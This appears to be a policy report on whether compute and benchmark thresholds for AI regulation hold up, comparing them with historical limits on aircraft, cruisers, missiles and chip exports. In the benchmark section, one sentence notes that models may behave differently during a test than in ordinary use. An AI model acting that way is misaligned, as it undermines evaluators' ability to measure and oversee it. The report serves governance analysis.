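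Hooker's other arguments don't depend on parameter counts. A compute threshold treats two models alike even if only one has had safety training. A new architecture can change how capable a model is for a given amount of compute. Developers can also improve a finished model in ways that add almost nothing to its training compute, such as connecting it to a search tool or letting it read a whole book along with the question.

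Heim and Koessler also expected such improvements, but predicted that techniques applied after the main training run would not let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually.

### What counts, and who does the counting

Heim and Koessler found no standard way to measure training compute and proposed counting only the main training run. They noted that later training usually added about 1 percent and rarely more than 14 percent. The EU chose a broader total, which Recital 111 of the AI Act, as they quote it, says includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

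Generating synthetic data, text that a model writes for use in training, can account for much of the total compute. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion. Writing them all takes 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is four-fifths of the European threshold before the new model begins training. Counting only the tokens the developer kept would give a tenth of that. Under the recital, the larger figure seems to apply, since the developer produced the discarded text for the same purpose.

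The compute total also depends on which models and experiments are counted. Hooker pointed out that products often combine several models. Three models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each add up to 1.8 × 10²⁵, yet none crosses 10²⁵ alone. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts only the final training run, although OpenAI learned how to train the model from earlier experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments.

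Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, drafted a definition for a different rule, a limit on the compute that companies use to improve AI. They wanted the definition to work even if companies reframed their activities to escape it, so they preferred to count too much rather than too little.

The developer counts the compute it uses and reports the total to the regulator. If the developer rents its chips, the rental company can roughly check that total from the number of chips and the hours of use, without seeing the model's design or data. If the developer owns its data centres, no rental company can make this check.

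Misreporting is therefore possible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how a developer might split a training run into many small jobs that each obey a limit on cluster size but together exceed a compute threshold. Inspectors who could not link the records might miss it. This case is hypothetical, and the research on loopholes contains no real one. Outsiders would also struggle to expose a modest lie. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are typically wrong by about a factor of two, so outsiders could not reliably use them to show that a developer who reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP had actually used 1.5 × 10²⁵.

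### The same ability for less compute

A threshold can lose its meaning even if every developer counts honestly. Researchers keep finding better training methods and better data, so a model learns more from each operation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years

compute needed = original compute ÷ rᵗ

If an ability needs 10²⁵ FLOP and the compute required falls by a factor of *r* = 3 each year, then two years later it needs 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer could then match a model trained at the European threshold with a ninth of the compute.

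Three was an assumption, and most recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' scores on many tests with their training compute and release dates, and gives a central estimate of 6. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of 10, including gains from later training. Ho sees an 80 percent probability that the figure is between 2 and 50.

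| Source of the yearly factor | Yearly factor | FLOP needed after two years for what took 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the example | 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6 | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 | 4.0 × 10²¹ |

If Ho's best guess is right, an ability that once took enough compute to suggest systemic risk would take only 10²³ FLOP two years later. The EU uses that figure as a rough marker for a general-purpose model. The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten, which would equal one year of progress at the best guess, about three years at the low end and seven months at the high end.

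These figures are very uncertain. An estimate requires each model's compute, ability and date, but companies often keep the compute secret. Some methods also assume that all developers have equally good software, and Ho reports an argument that correcting this could make one estimate up to nine times slower. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much faster estimate by fitting trends to the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. Ho warns that such trends are often based on only a few models.

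Progress may also be slower for small training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together the improvements cut compute by a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if their separate gains had multiplied. But the transformer, the design behind most current language models, gained a larger advantage over an older design as scale increased. It cut compute by a factor of about 8 at one level of performance and 29 at a higher one. The researchers concluded that better algorithms had helped large developers more than small developers. Ho finds this plausible but notes that they extrapolated from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³ FLOP.

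Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also worked at small scale. They paired each year's public training recipe with each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If those gains multiply, the combined reduction is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. But 10¹⁹ FLOP is a millionth of the European threshold, and leading companies have private methods and data.

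If progress depends on scale, most of the models that a threshold misses will come from well-funded companies training somewhat below it. A hobbyist with a few chips would gain much less than the full factor of 10.

Progress may also have accelerated since researchers made most of these estimates. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its main training run. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with its large training runs, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used more compute. If so, the jump is largely a one-off, and thresholds will not keep going out of date at the 2026 rate.

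A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, because developers keep training larger ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median projection of 81 models exceeding even 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler point out that a regulator who lowers the threshold to keep up with better methods will cover start-ups and universities, while one who raises it to spare them will miss models with abilities that once caused concern.

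### Learning from a larger model

Distillation is one of the quickest ways to get more ability from less compute. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" to imitate its answers, which is easier than learning the same patterns from raw text. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's measured ability with 3 percent of the training compute. At that ratio, a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could produce a student trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the European threshold. DistilBERT was a small model for fairly simple language tasks, so the ratio may not carry over. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold.

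The EU has since largely closed this gap on paper by adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes a further safeguard, the EU's power to designate models below the threshold. But a company that distils a competitor's model from its public answers may not know how much compute the competitor used. California's total doesn't clearly include the compute used to train a separate teacher model.

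Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related technique, model expansion, in which a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it. They estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. A rule that counts the compute from both stages would still miss an expanded model if the total fell below the threshold.

Developers have commercial reasons to distil models, because small ones are cheaper and faster to run. A distilled model that falls below a threshold is therefore not evidence that anyone was avoiding the rule.

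### More training after the main run

The biggest surprise since 2024 has been how much ability developers can add after the main run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, such as mathematics questions with checkable answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Anthropic published some comparisons in December 2026, and a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the figures for four OpenAI models:

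| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. It also beat GPT-4.5, which was better at predicting text, by 12 points. This counts against Heim and Koessler's prediction about leapfrogging, but the table doesn't show how large a leap o3 made because it gives no compute totals. Extra training accounts for only part of the gain, because o1 and o3 also use more computation to work through a problem before they answer.

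Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Earlier models in the series had each been about 100 times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend. Epoch AI says the trend reversed because OpenAI concentrated on later training of a smaller model. A compute threshold could therefore have covered GPT-4.5 and missed its more capable successor, without OpenAI trying to avoid it.

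The EU's broad definition of training compute has held up better than Heim and Koessler's narrow one, which counts only the main training run. If developers use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, the EU's total will at least rise.

A newer proposal has the same weakness. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests that developers adopt shared safety standards that draw on pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomes the idea but objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Anthropic also warned that developers could shift the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Nobody has yet imposed a limit on pretraining, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the argument that one would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement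 learning, which has safety problems of its own.

### More computation for each answer

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. A user can often get better answers by letting the model reason longer, or by having it try a problem many times and selecting the best attempt. Because this happens after training, it doesn't add to the model's training compute.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the effect, in powers of ten:

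effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual computation on a problem performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The extra inference adds 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, powers of ten to the training's 24, for a total of 26.8. The model's training compute is a tenth of the European threshold, but on that problem it performs like a model well above the American one. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference usually replaces about 100 times the training compute.

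Ord notes that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help, and that it helps most with problems that have checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. But developers were quickly raising the plateaus, and OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

Cost is another limit. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times the computation costs $100. Few people would pay that for everyday questions, but someone with one hard problem to solve might. A compute threshold is therefore least reliable for harms that depend on a few very good answers, such as help with a weapon, and more reliable for harms that require a model to do a lot of work cheaply.

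Adding inference compute to the threshold is difficult because, as Ord points out, the total then depends on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't know how much computation other people will use to run it.

Ord wrote when the growth of pretraining seemed to be slowing, and was unsure whether it would stop. Any pause was short. The compute used to train the largest models kept growing, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026. Developers have used extra inference in addition to larger training runs, rather than in place of them.

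*Beyond Training* (2026), a later survey of ways to govern inference, reports an emerging view that training compute is still useful for screening models but can't be the only basis for regulation. Heim and Koessler said much the same in 2024. They were right that compute is easy to measure early and needs to be supplemented with other tests, but they underestimated what developers could do after the main training run. Hooker was right that fixed numbers would lose their meaning, but developers still use very large amounts of compute for many of the most capable models, so a threshold still identifies most of them. It is much weaker evidence that a model below it is safe.

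### Has anyone avoided a compute threshold?

Pistillo and Villalobos call the techniques they describe "potential" loopholes and don't document a developer using one to escape a rule. According to Hooker, a developer could also have escaped Executive Order 14110's lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Two existing models, Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b, had some biological ability without being trained mainly on biological data. They are evidence that the gap existed, but not that anyone had used it on purpose.

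If developers were avoiding the European threshold, one sign would be an unusual number of models just below 10²⁵ FLOP and few just above it. Qwen2.5-72B is just below, at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but one model is too few to establish a pattern, and published compute estimates are too imprecise to reveal a small cluster.

Developers also have limited incentive to avoid the threshold. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP can easily trim a tenth of it, but one planning 10²⁶ would have to give up nine-tenths of its compute, and much of the model's ability, to escape duties that consist mostly of testing and reporting. So far there is little sign that developers have trimmed runs to fit, just as there was little sign that the Army trimmed its missile designs to fit the 200-mile limit.

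### Training for the test

Developers can raise a benchmark score without making a model much more capable. The simplest way is contamination, in which the test's questions and answers end up in the training data. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model can solve 60 percent of them without having seen the answers. If it has memorised the answers to 100 and solves 60 percent of the remaining 400, it gets 340 right, or 68 percent. The score is the same whether the developer included the answers deliberately or collected them by accident with other web data.

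A developer can also train on material that resembles the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured the effect of this with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They trained models with different proportions of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions. Raising the proportion from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Some of that gain may be real improvement at answering such questions, but it is weak evidence of improvement at other kinds of work.

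Companies had unequal access to this data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of it and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with published weights together received 29.7 percent.

### Publishing the best score

The same study, by Singh and colleagues, found clear evidence of selective reporting. It examined about 2 million Arena contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The site had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately, publish the best result and withhold the others. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had as many as 27 private versions on the site.

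Reporting only the best of several versions raises scores even when the versions are equally good. If chance shifts each measured rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Real versions also differ in quality. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

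Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The companies were apparently following the site's unstated policy, so their conduct was not evasion, and no law depended on the ratings.

Developers want high scores on leaderboards, but a legal threshold would give them a reason to score low. If a score of 60 percent brought new duties, a developer might aim for 59. It could test ten versions and submit the weakest, or allow the model fewer attempts and tools. Choosing the lowest of ten scores would lower the reported result by chance as much as choosing the highest raises it on a leaderboard. Heim and Koessler had this kind of manipulation in mind when they preferred compute thresholds, though it remains hypothetical because no current law sets such a score. Accidental contamination would push some models over a threshold even though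 they lacked the ability it was supposed to detect.

Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

### When the leading models pass

Even an honestly run benchmark goes out of date. Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5 percent. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them.

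A threshold of 50 percent on Tier 4 would have covered no model in July 2025, and by September 2026 it would have covered at least one. Whether that makes the threshold obsolete depends on why the legislator chose 50 percent. If models that reach that level were dangerous, the rule should cover all of them. If the legislator wanted to cover only the few most advanced models, the threshold would soon cover too many.

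High scores can also overstate practical ability. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair faults in real software, and automatic tests check the repairs. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed. A regulator that took the scores literally when judging whether AI can replace programmers would have set the threshold too low.

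New tests are also getting harder to make. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A regulator can still use a saturated test to check that a new model has passed a fixed level, but not to measure how far beyond it the model has gone.

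## Other numerical limits in arms and technology control

Compute thresholds have not been in force long enough to show how long such limits usually last, but older limits on weapons and computers have fuller records. Five are similar enough to the 200-mile limit or the AI thresholds to compare: the weight limits on Army aircraft in Wilson's memorandum, the cruiser limits of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the range limits on South Korean missiles, the American limits on computer exports, and the later American limits on AI chip exports.

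These five cases are not a random sample. American officials wrote or helped write all of them. Limits that caused a public dispute are also easier to find than limits that everyone quietly obeyed, so these cases probably make numerical limits look more troublesome than they usually are.

### The weight of Army aircraft

The aircraft limits are the closest comparison, because Wilson set them for the same services on the same day as the missile limit. Army aeroplanes could weigh no more than 5,000 pounds empty, and helicopters no more than 20,000. Weight was a proxy for an aircraft's job. A light aeroplane could carry messages or spot targets for artillery, while a heavier one might carry troops or bombs, jobs the Air Force regarded as its own.

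The services had already tried several versions of this rule. Wolf records that in May 1949 they agreed on limits of 2,500 pounds for the Army's aeroplanes and 4,000 for its helicopters. In October 1951 their civilian heads, Frank Pace and Thomas Finletter, replaced the weight limits with a list of jobs that Army aircraft could do. The Army went on acquiring more and larger helicopters, and in November 1952 Pace and Finletter restored a weight limit of 5,000 pounds, but only for aeroplanes. Either service could ask the Secretary of Defense to review the figure and keep it "realistic in the light of technical developments and assigned missions". Wolf's introduction to a later directive traces the 20,000-pound helicopter limit to this agreement, but the text he reprints has no such limit.

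In 1956 Wilson kept the 5,000-pound limit and added the helicopter limit, which Trest says was twice what Admiral Radford had recommended. In March 1957 he issued a formal directive that repeated both limits and his power to grant exceptions. He also cancelled the 1952 agreement, including its clause on reviewing the 5,000-pound figure, so the written rule allowed exceptions to the limits but did not provide for changing them.

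Army aviators disliked the limits and partly blamed their own service. A week after the memorandum, Aviation Week (1956) reported that top Army aviation officers privately blamed the limits on the Army's eagerness for ballistic missiles. General Hamilton Howze, then the Army's director of aviation, recalls in *The Foundation of Air Mobility, 1955-1962* that his office argued that the Army should buy aircraft to suit its approved mission and disregard "an arbitrary weight figure". General Twining of the Air Force opposed lifting the limit, pointing out that a reconnaissance aeroplane could be refitted to deliver weapons, so the Army might build a tactical air force under another name.

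The exceptions began with the memorandum itself. The five De Havilland transports that Wilson had just approved for testing were DHC-4s, later called the Caribou. In the text Albertson reprints, Wilson added that he was considering another aeroplane, still in development. He didn't name it, but it was probably the Grumman Mohawk, a twin-turboprop surveillance aircraft. Howze puts the Mohawk's empty weight at about 12,000 pounds and the Caribou's at 17,000, or 2.4 and 3.4 times the limit.

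The Army eventually got waivers to buy both aircraft in quantity. Part of the argument for the Caribou was that the Air Force was leaving a gap. According to *heavy issues*, a short history of the aircraft in the Kaiserslautern American newspaper, the Air Force was phasing out its only light tactical transport, the C-123, and the Army ordered 173 Caribous. The original exception had been for five test aircraft.

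Twining's warning about reconnaissance aeroplanes later proved correct in the case of the Mohawk. In 1962 Howze led a board that tested new uses of Army aircraft, and Mohawks dropped 1,100-pound bombs at its demonstration for the Joint Chiefs and the service secretaries. The weight limit had been a crude way to keep the Army from acquiring attack aircraft, but it would have excluded the Mohawk.

The helicopter limit mattered much less. The Army's most important helicopter, the Huey, weighed only about a quarter of the permitted 20,000 pounds, and the Army bought about 12,000 of them. Planners assumed they could ask for permission to develop a much heavier machine. The U.S. Army Aviation Board's *Draft Military Characteristics, Flying Crane Vehicle* called for an aircraft that could lift ten tons, and made its development subject to the Secretary's approval in line with the 1956 memorandum.

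Helicopters gave the Army another way to acquire firepower from the air. *The 1962 Howze Board and Army Combat Developments* (Stockfisch, 1994) describes how Colonel Jay Vanderpool and a handful of men at the Army's aviation school began fitting weapons to helicopters in their free time in 1956. Their first armed machine was a small H-13 with two machine guns and rockets. They chose a helicopter because they saw little hope of getting an armed aeroplane "through the Pentagon". This work began before Wilson's memorandum, so the 1956 limits can't have caused it, but the 5,000-pound limit on aeroplanes was already four years old.

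Vanderpool's helicopters complied with the weight limit, but it was less clear whether they complied with Wilson's separate ban on using Army aircraft for close combat air support. Howze cheerfully admits that the weapons experiments were "a bit illegal". In 1975 the Army and the Air Force settled the matter by agreeing that an attack helicopter did not perform close air support, because it belonged to the ground unit and extended that unit's own firepower. The definition had some basis, since ground commanders controlled the helicopters directly while the Air Force managed its aircraft centrally. But it was also relabelling, and it came after Congress had asked why the country needed both attack helicopters and close air support aircraft.

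Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, stopped enforcing the 5,000-pound weight limit. When a House subcommittee asked him about it, he answered, "We are not applying any such limitations" (Albertson 2022, *Sixty Years Ago*). He repeated the point at an Army association meeting in March 1962. Wilson's version of the limit therefore lasted at most five years and four months in practice, regardless of when it was formally cancelled.

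In April 1966 the chiefs of staff of the Army and the Air Force, General Harold Johnson and General John McConnell, signed an agreement, which Wolf reprints, to divide aircraft between the services by type instead of weight. The Army gave up its Caribous and all future aeroplanes designed for tactical transport. In return, the Air Force gave up its claims to helicopters that moved, supplied or gave fire support to Army troops within a theatre of war. The Army kept the Mohawk, which was not a transport.

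Weight did track what an aeroplane could do, so Stockfisch is too harsh in thinking that limits on weight, as well as distance, "seemed to make no particular sense" as a way to divide the services' work. But the weight limit restricted only the size of each aircraft, not how many the Army could have. Early in 1957 the Army planned to expand from 3,516 aircraft to 8,486 within about two years. By 1971 it had about 12,000 (Goldberg and Smith, 1971, *Army-Air Force Relations*).

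### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a battleship-building race. The treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. For other warships it set no total, but limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Britain had recently built cruisers of nearly that size with 7.5-inch guns and did not want to scrap them, so the negotiators set the limit just above the largest cruisers of the day.

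A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight and so varies with what is on board. The treaty's negotiators therefore defined "standard" displacement as that of the ship complete, crewed and armed, with ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. They also specified a ton of 2,240 pounds. Wilson's memorandum specified neither the load a missile would carry nor the kind of mile used in its 200-mile limit.

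Before the treaty, most cruisers were much smaller than its 10,000-ton limit. Britain's wartime C class displaced a little over 4,000 tons. Afterwards the limit became the standard size in all five navies, because a smaller cruiser risked meeting one with heavier guns. By the end of 1936 they had laid down nearly sixty cruisers with guns of about 8 inches, most of them close to 10,000 tons. Since the treaty did not restrict the number of cruisers, it also shifted some of the naval competition from battleships to cruisers.

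Navies could lawfully build cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit, but designers had to divide that weight among guns, engines and armour, so many early treaty cruisers had thin armour. American designers were so cautious about weight that USS *Pensacola* came out some 900 tons under the limit, which they could have used for protection.

Other cruisers exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. Japan's *Myōkō* class displaced roughly 11,000 tons and its *Takao* class rather more, while Italy's *Zara* class displaced more than 11,500. Some of the Japanese excess began as poor weight control during construction, but both governments evaded the limit by continuing to declare 10,000 tons. Anyone who can measure a ship's hull and see how deep it sits can estimate its weight, but the treaty provided for no inspections. The British learned that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was well over the limit only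 when she had to dock at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

The powers revised the rules twice. At London in 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan limited themselves to 18, 15 and 12 cruisers with the larger guns. They put cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less in a separate category. Japan promptly built the *Mogami* class for that category, giving each ship fifteen 6.1-inch guns. After leaving the treaty system, it replaced each ship's fifteen guns with ten 8-inch guns. The two-stage missile that Wilson suggested in August 1957 would have left room for a similar change. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France agreed to stop building 8-inch cruisers for several years and to limit new cruisers to 8,000 tons.

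Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936, almost fifteen years after the powers signed it. The limit had clearly been holding designers back, since the next large class of American heavy cruisers, the wartime *Baltimore* class, displaced about 14,000 tons.

### South Korean missiles

In September 1978 South Korea tested its first ballistic missile, which it had developed from an American anti-aircraft missile, the Nike Hercules. The United States worried about an arms race on the peninsula, and it had leverage because South Korea depended on American technology and protection. In 1979 South Korea accepted guidelines that limited its ballistic missiles to a range of 180 kilometres with a warhead of 500 kilograms.

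The guidelines named a payload because a missile's range depends on it. A rocket's speed when its fuel runs out depends on how much lighter it has become:

speed at burnout = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass at burnout)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The payload is part of both masses, so a heavier one brings their ratio closer to one and reduces the speed. For a fairly short flight, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth,

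range ≈ speed² ÷ *g*

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Because range depends on the square of the speed, a modest loss of speed costs a lot of distance. Take an imaginary missile with 4,000 kilograms of fuel, an empty weight of 1,000 kilograms without its warhead, and an exhaust speed of 2,200 metres per second.

| Payload | Mass at launch ÷ mass at burnout | Speed at burnout | Approximate range |
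|---|---|---|---|
| 500 kg | 5,500 ÷ 1,500 = 3.67 | 2,860 m/s | 830 km |
| 1,000 kg | 6,000 ÷ 2,000 = 3.00 | 2,420 m/s | 600 km |
| 2,000 kg | 7,000 ÷ 3,000 = 2.33 | 1,860 m/s | 350 km |

The same missile could therefore exceed a 500-kilometre limit with a light warhead and comply with a heavy one. If a rule limits only range, people can dispute which payload to assume. Limiting both range and payload does not stop an owner from fitting a lighter warhead later.

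The two governments loosened the guidelines in stages, usually after North Korea had shown a new capability. North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and in January 2001 the two governments raised the range limit to 300 kilometres and kept the payload limit at 500 kilograms. Those are the figures used by the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict missile exports, which South Korea joined that year. In October 2012 they raised the range limit to 800 kilometres and allowed heavier payloads at shorter ranges, with about a tonne at roughly 500 to 550 kilometres and up to two tonnes at 300. Those steps are close to the ranges of the imaginary missile, so South Korea could use one basic design for several missions.

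In November 2017, two months after North Korea's sixth nuclear test, the United States and South Korea removed the payload limit on South Korean missiles but kept the 800-kilometre range limit. In 2020 they lifted restrictions on solid fuel for space rockets. Presidents Joe Biden and Moon Jae-in ended the missile guidelines on 21 May 2021.

After 2001, the guidelines did not limit the range of cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft, if the payload was no more than 500 kilograms. This allowed South Korea to develop cruise missiles that reportedly flew 1,000 kilometres or more while its ballistic missiles were still limited to 300. After the payload limit on ballistic missiles was lifted in 2017, it could also develop, within the rules, one with a warhead of about two tonnes and a range of 800 kilometres. South Korea also lobbied openly for each change to the guidelines, and waited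 a long time for some of them. The first range limit lasted more than 21 years.

### Computers measured in MTOPS

During the Cold War the United States and its allies restricted exports of powerful computers, which could help an adversary design nuclear weapons or break codes. By the 1990s American rules measured a computer in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated the figure from the machine's specifications. They gave full credit for operations on 64-bit numbers and two-thirds for operations on 32-bit numbers, then combined the totals for all its processors. MTOPS measured a rate, whereas AI rules count total operations.

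From January 1996, President Bill Clinton's administration divided countries into four groups for its controls on computer exports. The third group had about fifty countries, including China, India and Russia. A company needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to military users in these countries, or one above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian users.

Ordinary products soon reached these limits. The 2,000 MTOPS threshold was meant for scarce and dangerous machines, but in 1999 it began to cover desktop computers that people used to edit photographs. Apple's new Power Mac G4 exceeded it that year, and Apple made an advertisement in which tanks surrounded the machine to protect it. Intel's processors were about to pass the threshold too.

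Congress had made the number harder to change. A 1997 law required companies to notify the government before exporting computers above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group. It also required the President to report to Congress and then wait 180 days before raising that figure. If performance doubles every 18 months, computers become about 26% faster during that wait (2^(6/18) ≈ 1.26), so a new threshold would already be out of date when it took effect. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

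Computer makers lobbied hard, and the administrations of Clinton and George W. Bush kept raising the threshold for military users in the third group:

| Date announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Increase over the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| In force from January 1996 | 2,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 3.3 times |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 1.9 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 2.2 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
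| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The threshold rose 95-fold in six years, doubling about every eleven months. Single processors were improving more slowly, but officials also had to allow for multiprocessor servers, which companies were selling in growing numbers for ordinary business use.

Raising the threshold also could not stop a buyer from linking many small computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that did the work of a supercomputer. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged the control system ineffective, partly for this reason. Choosing a cluster to escape the rule was avoidance, but most buyers chose clusters because they were cheap. By the end of 2000 many American laboratories were building them too.

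In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations a second). The new formula counted only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, which mattered most for scientific work. It multiplied them by 0.9 for vector processors, a specialised design in some supercomputers, and by 0.3 for ordinary ones. The first threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a computer with ordinary processors could reach 2.5 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.3) before it needed a licence. Through these weights, the department built its judgement about which machines were sensitive into the unit. The threshold still went out of date, and officials raised it several times.

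### AI chips designed beneath the line

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so both the chips' speed and the speed of the links between them matter. The rule covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The processing score is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

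The A100 from Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, performed 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score was 312 × 16, or 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so the rule covered it. Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but links of 400 gigabytes a second. The company said openly that the chip met the government's test. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of its newer H100 with links cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. The H800 scored about 15,800, more than three times the processing threshold, but was still legal to sell because its links were slow enough.

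This is a clear example of avoidance, and it was unusually fast. Nvidia had some warning, because the department had told it by letter in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licences. It could also slow the links on an existing chip instead of designing a new one, whereas an Army engineer who wanted to fit a missile under the 200-mile limit would have needed years.

The slower links were a handicap, but a smaller one than the department had hoped. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and arranged the work to reduce communication delays. The training used about 2.8 million chip-hours.

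On 17 October 2023, after 375 days, the department announced a replacement. The new rule dropped the link-speed test, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to cover a chip, and the A800 and H800 needed licences. It also added a performance-density test, which divided the processing score by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a company could have split one powerful chip into several small ones that each fell below 4,800.

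Nvidia then designed for the new numbers. In a middle band of the rule, a chip for data centres fell under the controls if it scored at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more. Nvidia's H20 performed 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

processing score = 148 × 16 = 2,368

performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

Its score was 1.3 percent below the first limit, and its density was about 9 percent below the second. Nvidia also cut the performance of its RTX 4090 gaming graphics card by about a tenth to make a version for China that scored just under 4,800.

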